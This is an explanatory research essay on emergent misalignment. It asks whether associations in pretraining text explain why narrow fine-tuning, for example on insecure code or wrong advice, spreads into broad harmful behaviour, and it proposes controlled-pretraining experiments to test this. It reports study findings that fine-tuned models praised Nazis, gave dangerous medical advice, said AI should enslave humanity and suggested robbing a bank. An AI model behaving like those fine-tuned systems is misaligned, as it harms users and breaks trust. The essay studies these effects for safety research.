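# Controlled pretraining on altered corpora as a test of whether text associations cause broad fine-tuning transfer

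## Fine-tuning that spreads, and the explanation from corpus associations

In controlled pretraining, researchers train several language models from scratch on versions of a corpus that differ in one chosen respect, then compare how the models behave. Fine-tuning a model to adopt one narrow habit sometimes changes its behavior in unrelated areas. One explanation is that the cause lies in the pretraining text, and altering that text is the most direct way to test this.

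A language model computes the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) coming next in a stretch of text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers run the model over a large corpus of web pages, books and code, and gradually adjust the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Pretraining from scratch starts with random weights, before any training for a particular task. The resulting model can continue any kind of document, from a forum quarrel to an encyclopaedia entry, so developers then train it to answer requests as an assistant. They also train it to refuse dangerous requests, which is called safety training.

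Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples. In narrow fine-tuning, those examples all come from one task or topic. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on its own customer letters, expecting it to write better letters and otherwise behave the same. Broad transfer is a change in behaviour outside the task or topic of the fine-tuning data.

### Insecure code

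The best-known case comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, who reported it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an answer containing a security hole (as described by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). The users did not ask for insecure code, and the assistant did not warn them about it.

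According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), the publisher's Japanese summary of the paper, the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, against 0% for the original. These answers included praise of Nazis, dangerous medical advice and the opinion that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this broad transfer emergent misalignment, meaning that training on narrowly harmful examples makes a model give harmful answers in unrelated areas. The 20% figure applies only to the selected questions and doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

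*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets. One pairs the same user requests with secure code. The other keeps the insecure answers but changes the user's message to ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as examples for a course on secure programming. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The second control matters more here because its answers contain the same code that led to broad misalignment with the original requests. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant needs bad intentions to slip flawed code to an unsuspecting user, but not to supply it to a teacher who asks for it.

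Dubiński and colleagues later found misalignment in the teaching control too. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, on the teaching set and then put the usual test questions inside a message about preparing class materials. Misaligned answers rose from near zero to an average of 7.1%. Models trained on sound code stayed near zero with or without the message, so its wording alone did not cause the increase. In GPT-4o, the same procedure produced only 0.3% misaligned answers. So in GPT-4.1, the teaching frame limits misalignment to prompts that resemble the training data but does not remove it.

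The effect does not require code either. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Fine-tuning on wrong advice in any one of these areas produced broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on correct advice did not. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance advice was asked for ten quick ways to make money and listed robbing a bank first.

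### Archaic bird names

The training data in the second case is harmless. In another 2025 paper, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for the name of a bird with one of 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk." The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as though it were living in the 19th century. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models.

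In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied two such models further, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it, both far smaller than the leading commercial systems. They trained each model on 600 requests for an archaic name, all beginning with the word "Michael". When general questions mentioned Michael, at most 10% of the answers showed a 19th-century persona, as judged by another language model that the researchers found lenient. They then added 20,000 requests beginning with "James" or "Alice", answered with names from the same book that are still current. The rate for questions mentioning Michael rose to 71.9% in Qwen3-8B and 77.3% in Gemma-3-4b-it, but stayed low for questions mentioning other names.

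This result seems odd at first, since the added examples contain nothing archaic. Clarke and colleagues propose that, without a contrast, training ties the archaic style to naming birds, which general questions don't involve. Once other bird requests get modern answers, the word "Michael" distinguishes the requests that get archaic ones, and that word can appear in any prompt. Each model's pretraining corpus was the same with and without the additions, so the corpus alone does not determine how far a habit spreads.

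### The explanation from associations

According to Nature Asia's English press release for the *Nature* paper, it was still unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another. The association explanation is that the spread reflects patterns learned in pretraining. A model predicts the next token better if it can infer what sort of document it is reading and what sort of person wrote it. An obsolete bird name is evidence of an old book, and old books contain old opinions. Code with a concealed vulnerability is evidence of a careless or malicious author, who may well write other unpleasant things. By learning these regularities, the model in effect learns which behaviours go together, so fine-tuning on one of them makes the others more likely too.

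OpenAI explains emergent misalignment similarly, proposing that models can represent many personas, including a misaligned one, "presumably as a result of training on diverse internet text". There is fairly direct evidence for such a persona in the finished model, but OpenAI only presumes that it comes from the training corpus.

An association, in this context, is a statistical dependence in the corpus between two behaviours, traits or topics. Its simplest form is co-occurrence, the appearance of two things in the same document or the same window of text. Prevalence is a different quantity: how often one behaviour appears in the corpus, whatever appears with it. The usual first measure of co-occurrence is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

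PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

In an invented corpus of 1,000,000 documents, careless code appears in 10,000 and harmful advice in 20,000. If the two were independent, 1% of 2% of the documents, or 200, would contain both. If 1,600 do, the ratio of observed to expected documents is 8 and the PMI is 3 bits. In a second version of the corpus, some documents without harmful advice are replaced so that harmful advice appears in 40,000, of which 3,200 also contain careless code. The total with careless code stays at 10,000. A model trained on the second version sees twice as much harmful advice, but the PMI is still 3 bits, so careless code is no better a sign of harmful advice, relative to chance, than before.

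PMI misses a good deal. A list of birds from 1838 may contain no opinion on politics or the position of women, so the old names and the old opinions might hardly ever share a document. They can still be associated through a shared source, the writing of the period. If s stands for the kind of source, and the bird name a and the opinion b are independent once the source is known, then

P(b | a) = Σₛ P(b | s) × P(s | a)

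and a can be strong evidence for b without the two ever meeting on a page.

The explanation also depends on an assumption about fine-tuning. The formula describes text that contains the old name, but the fine-tuned model gives old-fashioned answers even to prompts that mention no bird. To explain those answers, one has to assume that training a model to produce *a* makes it behave more generally as if the source of *a* were writing. That may be roughly how fine-tuning works in GPT-4.1, but document counts can't establish it, and the small models of Clarke and colleagues mostly didn't behave this way until the contrasting examples were added.

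### Rival explanations

The broad change might be easier for training to reach than the narrow one. Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps that reduce error on the examples, and "give harmful answers" may take a smaller or more stable change than "give harmful answers about Python and nowhere else". Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, credit this finding to Soligo and colleagues, who compared the efficiency and stability of the two solutions. Zhang and colleagues also tried to steer training away from the broad solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules. They found no run that learned the advice equally well while staying meaningfully better behaved in general. This fits the idea that the broad solution is hard to avoid, although other changes to training could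 still uncover a narrow one.

Ease and association are not fully separate explanations, though. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises the case for the broad solution as resting on its stability, its lower training error and its greater influence in the pretraining distribution. If the corpus made the broad solution easy, the two explanations merge. They differ only if the ease comes from the model's architecture or the training method, and would exist whatever text the model was pretrained on.

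Fine-tuning might also erode earlier safety training and expose behaviour learned in pretraining, but this seems unlikely to be the main explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that even benign fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Fine-tuning on sound code or correct advice should therefore weaken it too, yet it produced no comparable misalignment. Wang and colleagues ran their bad-advice experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with their pretrained ancestors question by question. On their two larger question sets, the correlation between the models' harmlessness scores and those of their ancestors was only about 0.3. A model returned to its pretrained state should match its ancestor more closely than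 that. It is also hard to see how losing safety training would make a model write as though it were 1838.

The remaining rival explanation concerns the model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes while reading a prompt. If two prompts produce similar patterns, training on one will tend to change the answer to the other. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) finds that this similarity, measured before fine-tuning, predicts where harmful answers appear. Two prompts might produce similar patterns because the corpus put their subjects together, or because both are requests for advice of similar length. When Li and colleagues rewrote fine-tuning sets from advice into code, or from code into advice, without changing the content, the rate of misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Surface features have misled researchers in this area before.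 *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models seemed to recover almost at once when trained on a few good examples, but that differences in response length explained most of the apparent recovery.

### Why counting does not settle it, and why retraining might

Finding a high PMI between careless code and cruel advice in GPT-4o's full pretraining corpus would support the association explanation only weakly, because co-occurrence is correlated with other properties that could also explain the transfer. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined facts such as which currency belongs to which country, and measured how closely a linear function approximates the model's internal mapping from one to the other. This measure correlated at 0.82 with how often the two terms co-occurred in pretraining, and at only 0.66 and 0.59 with how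 often each appeared separately. Things that often occur together therefore tend to have a more linear relation inside the model, and quite possibly one that is easier for training to act on. We cannot tell from a finished model which of these factors causes the transfer.

Statistical methods can estimate causal effects from observational data. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) applied them to 32 models and concluded that co-occurrence counts affect the factual predictions of BERT-like models, an older family that fills in missing words. The conclusion depends on a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities influence which, that the researchers drew from their own expertise. One can perhaps draw such a graph for capitals and countries, but a graph for careless code and cruelty would have to include the kind of website, its users'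 temper, the page's tone and many other factors. A common cause missing from the graph could produce the whole correlation.

The explanation is also too easy to fit to results after the fact. The teaching control contains the same insecure code as the harmful set, so a count that looks only at the code gives the same figure for both. A defender could reply that the relevant association is with code inserted silently, and that vulnerable code in lessons usually appears alongside harmless text. That is plausible, but if the teaching control had produced misalignment, the defender could have cited hacking tutorials instead. Accurate predictions are harder to make in advance. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine-learning researchers fine-tuning datasets from an automated search and asked them to predict a side effect.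 The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

Retraining lets the experimenter create a comparison instead of searching for a natural one. One model is trained on the ordinary corpus and another on a corpus in which careless code and harmful advice no longer go together, with the same architecture and training method. Both then receive the same safety training and the same narrow fine-tuning. The habit should spread equally in both models if the spread comes from erosion, from similarity in the format of the prompts, or from a training method that makes the broad solution easy. The association explanation, unlike these versions of its rivals, predicts a smaller spread in the second model.

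The corpus has to be altered in the right way, however. In the invented corpus above, deleting 1,400 of the 1,600 documents that contain both careless code and harmful advice lowers the PMI from 3 bits to about 0.3. It also cuts the prevalence of careless code by 14% and that of harmful advice by 7%, so the second model might behave better only because it was trained on less of either. This is one reason the experiment needs more than two models. The deletion also leaves indirect associations in place, because the remaining careless code and harmful advice may still come from the same forums and share a tone of voice. If so, and fine-tuning spread just as much as before, that would be evidence against an explanation based on co-occurrence within documents, but only weak evidence about associations across the whole corpus.

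## What an experiment must show before corpus associations count as a cause

Comparing one model from each corpus after the same narrow fine-tuning would not be enough, because a model that starts out better will also score better afterwards, even if the fine-tuned habit has spread just as far in both. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports such a starting gap between models with 6.9 billion weights, pretrained on web text with and without most of its discussion of AI. Before any fine-tuning, the models had to choose between two actions an AI might take. The one trained on ordinary text picked the misaligned action 45% of the time, against 31% for the one trained on filtered text.

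### Two corpora and two kinds of fine-tuning

The ideal experiment varies both the pretraining corpus and the fine-tuning data. Researchers pretrain some models on a linked corpus, in which two behaviours go together, and others on an unlinked corpus, in which they don't. They then fine-tune one copy of each model on the narrow harmful examples and another on a control set that has the same format and length but lacks the harmful habit. For insecure code, the control could be secure code written in answer to the same requests.

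Let Y(C, F) be the broad behaviour score of a model from corpus C after fine-tuning F, for instance the percentage of harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. The baseline shift is the difference that the corpus makes before narrow fine-tuning:

B = Y(linked, none) − Y(unlinked, none)

The difference in differences is the effect of narrow fine-tuning on models from the linked corpus minus its effect on models from the unlinked one:

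D = [Y(linked, narrow) − Y(linked, control)] − [Y(unlinked, narrow) − Y(unlinked, control)]

If D is positive, the same fine-tuning spreads further when the corpus links the behaviours. B can be large while D is zero, for example if filtering lowered every score by 14 points without changing the spread. Epidemiologists use the same expression for two exposures that may strengthen each other's effects. VanderWeele and Knol, in *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), write it as p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ and call it interaction on the additive scale.

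The experiment needs the control fine-tuning because almost any further training changes a model's answers. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Alpaca, a small assistant model, on truthful answers to questions that often attract false ones. Its rate of truthful answers on unseen questions rose from 39% to 74%. After the same amount of training on ordinary trivia the rate was 24%, and after training on questions from a search engine it was 38%, so general practice in answering questions doesn't explain the gain. But all of these runs started from the same pretrained model, so they provide only one of the two rows that D requires.

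Economists use difference-in-differences mostly when they can't assign the treatment themselves. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) uses it to estimate how much of its training text a language model memorises, and has to assume that trained and untrained text would have followed the same trend without training. Researchers who pretrain their own models can run all four combinations, so they don't need that assumption.

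### What the association predicts

Joshi and colleagues describe the shared source behind an indirect association in terms of agents, such as news organisations or individual writers. They call a cluster of agents with similar habits a persona.

Suppose that half the writers in a corpus are careless and half are careful. When careless writers write code it is bad 90% of the time, and when they give advice that is bad 90% of the time too. For careful writers both figures are 10%. Without further information, a reader should expect half of all advice to be bad. After one piece of bad code, Bayes' rule gives:

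P(careless | bad code) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

P(bad advice | bad code) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

In the linked corpus, one example of bad code therefore raises predicted bad advice from 50% to 82%. In the unlinked corpus, half the writers are still careless coders and half are still careless advisers, but the two traits are independent. A reader who sees bad code there learns only about the writer's coding, so predicted bad advice stays at 50%. Both corpora contain the same amounts of bad code and bad advice, so prevalence can't account for the 32-point difference.

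The calculation also shows that good code isn't a neutral control. In the linked corpus, one good example lowers predicted bad advice to 18%, so D is 64 points with good code as the control and 32 points with text that carries no information about carelessness. It would be better to run both controls, because otherwise nobody can tell how much of D comes from the control models getting better.

Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of a shared persona on small models trained from scratch on arithmetic. Each equation carried a label for the agent that wrote it, and each of four operators had a true and a false meaning. In one corpus, agents A and B nearly always used the true meanings and agent C nearly always used the false ones. In the other, these three agents were each truthful on only two operators, with little overlap between them. Four new agents appeared with three of the operators,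 and the researchers asked the models to complete these agents' equations for the fourth.

Models trained on the first corpus extended each new agent's habit, giving true answers for the most truthful agent and false answers for the least truthful one. Models trained on the second corpus showed no clear pattern and tended to give false answers for the most truthful agent, apparently because the known agent it most resembled was untruthful on that operator. The arrangement of habits across agents therefore affected how the models extended a habit to a new case. The corpora also differed in how many of the equations by A, B and C were true, about 63% in the first and about half in the second, but a larger share of true equations wouldn't explain why models trained on the first corpus answered falsely for the least truthful agent. A more serious limitation for the present question is that the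 models read the agent's label in the prompt, and the arithmetic experiment included no narrow fine-tuning.

### Whether fine-tuning works like inference

The 82% is what a reader should believe after seeing bad code. It applies to a fine-tuned model only if, as assumed above, training on bad code works much like an inference about the writer. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, calls this the inference account and contrasts it with an accumulation account, in which the weight changes that serve the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

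Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct give the inference account some support. He had the model read identical responses paired with a description of either a reckless or a cautious speaker, and found the few directions along which its internal activity differed most between the two. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning on harmful examples reduced the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. But blocking the chosen directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow habit, so the result doesn't show that broad misalignment can be prevented while the model still learns that habit. Nadaf adds that he took the directions from a model that had already been instruction-tuned, so they may not have come from the pretraining corpus.

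His results with code fit the inference account less well. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those fine-tuned on the same code framed as teaching material did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. If the models were inferring the writer's intentions, the teaching framing should have lowered the rate. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different personas apart. Such damage could change answers on many topics even if the model inferred nothing about who wrote the examples.

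Taken literally, the Bayesian calculation also predicts too large an effect. A second piece of bad code would raise predicted bad advice to 89%, and no number of examples could raise it above 90%. The insecure-code model of Betley and colleagues reached only about 20%. This mismatch is unsurprising, because real corpora have many more than two kinds of writer and GPT-4o had been through safety training. The latent-source model is therefore useful mainly for predicting the sign of D.

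### Points, ratios and log-odds

Even the sign can depend on how one measures the change. Suppose an experiment gives the following scores, where log-odds means ln[p / (1 − p)]:

| Corpus | After control fine-tuning | After narrow fine-tuning | Change in points | Ratio | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 5% | 35% | 30 | 7.0 | 2.33 |
| Unlinked | 2% | 31% | 29 | 15.5 | 3.09 |

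D is +1 in percentage points, meaning the habit spread slightly further in the models pretrained on the linked corpus, but −0.77 in log-odds, meaning it spread less far. Both calculations are correct, so a researcher who saw the scores first could choose the one that supported the conclusion they favoured.

In real data too, whether two exposures seem to strengthen or weaken each other can depend on the scale used. VanderWeele and Knol report lung cancer risks of 0.11% for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.95% for smoking alone, 0.67% for asbestos alone and 4.50% for both. The exposures strengthen each other when measured by risk differences, with an interaction of about 3 percentage points, but weaken each other when measured by risk ratios, because the combined ratio is only 0.78 of the product of the separate ones. More generally, if two exposures both affect an outcome,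 an interaction must appear on at least one of these scales. In a pretraining experiment, fine-tuning will nearly always affect the broad score, and changing the corpus often will as well. An interaction on some scale is therefore close to guaranteed, so finding one is weak evidence for the association explanation.

*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, calls an interaction removable if transforming the outcome makes it vanish. In its simulated example, two variables interact strongly in their effect on a quantity but not in their effect on its logarithm. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) shows that random assignment can make the assumption of common trends hold on every scale, which protects an estimate from bias. But random assignment doesn't settle whether a rise from 2% to 31% is larger than one from 5% to 35%, because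 the first is larger as a ratio and the second is larger in percentage points.

The choice of scale should depend on the question. Percentage points suit someone who wants to know how many more harmful answers users would receive. Log-odds are closer to the inference account, because under Bayes' rule each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds that the writer is careless, whatever the starting value. In the example of the two kinds of writer, one piece of bad code adds ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. The match is only approximate, since the experiment measures bad advice and not the model's belief about the writer. The researchers need to choose the scale before they see the results, and they should publish all four scores. Knol and VanderWeele (2012), in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*, found that authors often give too little information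 for readers to judge the interaction on both scales.

Some results would not depend on the choice of scale. If narrow fine-tuning left the unlinked models unchanged and made the linked ones worse, D would be positive on any scale that preserves the order of the scores. A third corpus could provide an even stronger test by reversing the association, so that careless coders are careful advisers. One example of bad code would then lower predicted bad advice from 50% to 18%. If fine-tuning on the same bad code made one group of models give worse advice and the other give better advice, the two effects would have opposite directions on every such scale. VanderWeele and Knol call this a qualitative or crossover interaction.

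### Changing the association and nothing else

A well-chosen scale doesn't help if the two corpora differ in more than the association. The most obvious risk is that they also differ in the share of careless writers. Suppose that only 1% of writers are careless instead of half, and that each kind of writer behaves as before. One piece of bad code now raises predicted bad advice from 10.8% to 16.7%, a rise of about 6 points instead of 32. A filter that removed most careless writers could therefore greatly reduce the spread, even if those who remained were still as careless in both code and advice.

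Exchanging passages avoids this better than deleting documents. In the invented corpus described earlier, 1,600 documents contain both careless code and harmful advice, where chance would give 200. An experimenter could swap the harmful passages in 1,400 of those documents with harmless passages from 1,400 documents with neither behaviour. The total for each behaviour stays the same, the overlap falls to 200 and the PMI falls from 3 bits to 0. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a similar small edit. They swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions, repeated part of a model's pretraining on the edited text, and found less gender bias. Transplanted passages may read oddly, so the linked corpus should undergo the same number of exchanges, chosen to leave the association intact.

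Where deletion is the only practical method, the experiment needs a placebo removal, in which researchers delete an equal amount of unrelated text. Nadkarni and colleagues warn that removing many documents also changes word frequencies and the mix of subjects, and they cite an earlier experiment that removed 30% of its corpus. Deleting random documents may not be a good placebo. According to *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026), filters for toxic language can remove a disproportionate amount of text in dialect, so the placebo should ideally remove the same amount of dialect text from the same kinds of website.

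How researchers replace the removed text also matters. Tice and colleagues removed the 9.30% of pretraining text that their filter flagged and replaced it by resampling from the rest. Their filtered corpus therefore had 500 billion tokens, but only 453.5 billion unique ones. A matching placebo corpus would lose the same amount of unrelated text and repeat some of the remainder in the same way.

Deletion can also reduce a model's knowledge. A model trained on very little insecure code may not recognise it as insecure, and so would have no basis for inferring anything about its author. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found that, in small models trained on artificial tasks, an unwanted habit spread further across topics when the model had learned the task well beforehand. The comparison covers only six tasks, but it suggests that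 a less capable model might show less spread regardless of the associations in its corpus.

The researchers should test each pretrained model's general ability and, more specifically, how well it tells secure code from insecure code. A placebo removal that reduces the model's knowledge as much as the real removal does helps rule out lost knowledge as the explanation. Nadkarni and colleagues tracked the test items they had not targeted and found that performance on them hardly changed.

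### Comparing models that learned the narrow habit equally well

Models pretrained on different corpora may also learn the fine-tuning task to different degrees. For example, narrow fine-tuning might raise insecure code by 80 points and harmful advice by 20 in the linked models, but by 40 and 10 in the unlinked models. The raw spread is twice as large in the linked models, but the relative spread (the change outside the fine-tuned task divided by the change inside it) is 0.25 in both. The unlinked corpus may only have made insecure code harder to learn.

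Askin and colleagues made this adjustment when they compared their six tasks. How well a model knew a task was still related to how far the habit spread, but more weakly, so unequal learning of the habit probably accounted for part of the relation. But relative spread becomes unstable when the model has barely learned the task, and Nadaf, for example, reports a ratio only if the uncertainty range of its denominator excludes zero. It also assumes that broad and narrow changes grow in proportion, which may not be true early in training. It would be safer to save each model at many points during fine-tuning and compare versions with equal scores on the narrow task.

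Ceilings and floors also distort comparisons. If fine-tuning adds 2 to a model's log-odds, a score of 50% rises to 88%, but one of 90% rises only to about 98.5% and one of 2% only to about 13%. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on a class of statistical models for choices, calls this difference in percentage-point changes a mechanical interaction, because it comes entirely from the different starting points and the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities. Two models whose baselines have shifted by different amounts can show such a difference even if the corpus association has no influence on the spread.

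Shorter or milder fine-tuning can keep the scores away from both ends of the scale. A finer measure also helps when harmful answers are rare. Nadaf compared the log-probabilities a model gave to a harmful and a harmless answer to the same question, which can detect a change too small to alter its written answers. On that measure, the first step of training on insecure code pushed the model slightly further towards harm than the first step on the teaching version did. The written answers later showed the opposite order, so the finer measure can supplement a count of harmful answers but shouldn't replace it.

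### Checking that the association has gone

Nadkarni and colleagues tested how well language models still learn simple facts, such as which city is the capital of France, when documents that mention both terms are removed from the training data. They used two open OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and looked for facts that each model first got right at a particular point in pretraining. They then went back to the previous checkpoint, replaced every document from the intervening stretch that contained both terms, and trained again.

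Accuracy on those facts fell, but it remained 30.7 to 66.5 points above the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either term suppressed the learning completely, but it changed between 17.3% and 43.7% of the text, compared with at most 4.7% for the narrower intervention. The researchers suggest that the model could have connected the two terms through earlier training text or through chains of documents. Starting from random weights would rule out the earlier text but not the chains. If a model can still learn a simple fact after its co-occurrences are removed, an association between careless code and cruel advice should be even harder to remove, because it may run through tone, website and period.

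Counts of the association should cover authors and websites as well as documents, preferably using a different classifier from the one that built the corpus. A test on the pretrained models is more informative. Researchers can give each model a document with bad code and a matched one with good code, and measure how likely the model is to continue each with harmful advice. In the latent-source example, the two probabilities would differ by 64 percentage points in a model trained on the linked corpus and would be equal in a model trained on the unlinked one. If both models showed the same gap, the treatment would have failed, and a D of zero would not be evidence about whether associations cause spread. If only the linked model showed the gap and D was still zero, that would be evidence against the inference account, because the model would have learned the association but fine-tuning would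 not have used it.

Intermediate corpora, or dose-response arms, add a further check. Mixing documents from the linked and unlinked corpora in different proportions changes the strength of the association while prevalence stays the same. If 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the text comes from the linked corpus, a reader who sees one piece of bad code should predict bad advice 50%, 58%, 66%, 74% and 82% of the time. A steady rise in spread along this series would be hard to attribute to an accident in how one corpus was made. The experimenter needs to vary the strength of the association, though, rather than prevalence. Askin and colleagues trained models on four corpora in which the unwanted kind of answer made up between 32.5% and 100% of the examples, so their series varied prevalence.

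### Counting models

Ten thousand answers from one model describe that model very well, but they are only one observation of what its corpus does. Tice and colleagues' error bars cover eight ways of wording and ordering the questions, but not the variation from repeating pretraining with a different seed, the random number that sets a run's initial weights and data order. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated the same stretch of training from the same weights, with the same data in the same order. They attribute the differences to how the work was divided among processors. Changing the seed can matter much more, as later experiments with artificial corpora show.

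The narrow and control versions of each model share a pretraining run, so the sensible procedure is to subtract one score from the other within each run before averaging. If the resulting effects have a standard deviation of s across seeds, and there are n seeds per corpus, then the standard error of D is:

SE(D) = s × √(2/n)

If s is 5 points, for illustration, three seeds per corpus give a standard error of about 4 points. A 20-point difference would be easy to detect. Detecting the 1-point difference in the table above at two standard errors would require about 200 pretrained models per corpus.

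Nobody is likely to fund this kind of experiment on natural text. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so even a modest design with three corpora (linked, unlinked and placebo) and three seeds for each would need around 180,000 GPU-hours before any fine-tuning began. Askin and colleagues call a controlled study of this kind in natural language computationally prohibitive. Small models and artificial languages make it feasible, but they leave out most of what makes web text interesting.

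### Three claims of different strength

If D is clearly positive, the placebo has no effect and the association did change, the experiment would establish that a corpus association *can cause* broad transfer, at least in models of that size trained on text of that kind. An experiment on a toy language could be enough to support this claim. The claim doesn't require the association to be the only cause, or transfer to vanish without it. Nadkarni and colleagues define a causal effect the same way, as a measurable change in behaviour after a controlled change to the data.

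Showing that an association is *necessary* for the spread is much harder. The spread would have to disappear in every corpus where the two behaviours are not associated, directly or indirectly, and it is hard to be sure that natural text contains no such link. The claim is easier to refute. In the table above, the unlinked models still went from 2% to 31%. If the checks confirmed that their corpus contained no association between the two behaviours, this result alone would show that broad transfer can occur without one. Nadaf describes his persona directions as necessary and sufficient for misalignment, but he is referring to directions inside one finished model. A model might need those directions whether they came from associations in its corpus, instruction training or something else.

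The claim that associations *explain most of the effect in deployed models* depends on how large their contribution is. In the same table, breaking the association removed 1 of the 30 points by which harmful answers had risen, or about 3% of the spread. With enough seeds, a D that small could be statistically certain and still leave nearly all of the spread unexplained. A large D wouldn't be enough to support the claim either, because researchers can make an artificial association far stronger than any on the web. They would also need to know how strong the association is in the text that commercial models learned from, how much spread an association of that strength produces, and whether the relation holds in much larger models that have been through safety training.

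## Artificial corpora with a controlled share of the unwanted behaviour

A toy language would be enough to show that a corpus association can cause broad transfer, and training small models on one takes little compute. In *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built such a language, pretrained models on mixtures with different shares of the unwanted behaviour, and then fine-tuned each model on one narrow habit. The share made almost no difference to how far the habit spread from an easy task, but a hard task's habit spread about twice as far with the largest share as with the smallest. However, none of their corpora links unwanted behaviour in one context to unwanted behaviour in another, so the experiment tests the effect of prevalence rather than association.

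### A language of hidden steps

The basic unit of the language is a step, which stands for an idea. The model receives only a string of two to five tokens that a small grammar produces for the step. Each grammar draws on 16 token types from a shared vocabulary of 512 and can produce at least three different strings. The same step can therefore appear as different strings, much as people phrase one idea in several ways.

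A domain plays the part of a topic. It has 16 steps and a map of which step may follow which, with a probability for each move. To write a prompt, the generator takes a random walk of three to six steps across the map. A task is a rule for choosing the answer from the walk, and each prompt opens with a few tokens that identify the task. Every task has two possible answers, one of which Askin and colleagues call aligned and the other misaligned. The names are arbitrary, because both answers are well formed and neither is better until later training favours one of them. These are six of the twelve tasks:

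| Task | Aligned answer | Misaligned answer |
|---|---|---|
| First or last | last step of the walk | first step |
| Most or least frequent | most frequent step | least frequent step |
| Ends or middle | first and last steps | middle step |
| Majority | step that fills over half the walk, or else the last step | first step that isn't the majority step |
| Unique or repeated | first step that occurs only once | first step that occurs more than once, or else the last step |
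| Collecting | every visited step from set 1 | every visited step from set 2 |

In an invented prompt for the first-or-last task, the generator opens with "ka mu", which identifies the task, and then writes step 9 as "ro ti", step 31 as "bel sa no" and step 4 as "du fi". The model receives "ka mu ro ti bel sa no du fi", followed by markers that end the prompt and open the answer. The aligned answer is step 4 in a fresh wording, perhaps "fi du lo", and the misaligned answer is step 9, perhaps "ti ro". A few closing tokens specific to the task follow either answer. The model can't reliably answer by copying the last two tokens of the prompt, because it has to work out where the last step begins and what other wording could express it.

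The collecting task is harder. Its rule splits all the steps into two fixed halves, and a step's tokens don't show which half it belongs to, so the model has to learn this for every step from examples.

### From random weights to a narrow habit

The models use the GPT-2 small architecture, which has about 124 million weights. Askin and colleagues pretrained each one from scratch for 15,000 updates, or about 246 million tokens. They then trained it for 3,000 updates on aligned answers to every task in every domain, to simulate the safety training of a commercial model. The narrow fine-tuning was much shorter, with eight updates of 16 examples each. These examples all had misaligned answers and came from a single cell, meaning one task in one domain.

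The evaluation covered all 96 combinations of eight domains and twelve tasks. A program checked which grammar could have produced each answer and classified the answer as aligned, misaligned or incoherent. This is an advantage over experiments in natural language, which mostly rely on another model to label answers as harmful.

For the corpus experiment, they pretrained four models on corpora in which the misaligned variant made up 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% and 100% of the examples. They then applied the narrow fine-tuning to two copies of each model, one on the first-or-last task, which was easiest for the aligned model, and the other on the collecting task, which was hardest for it.

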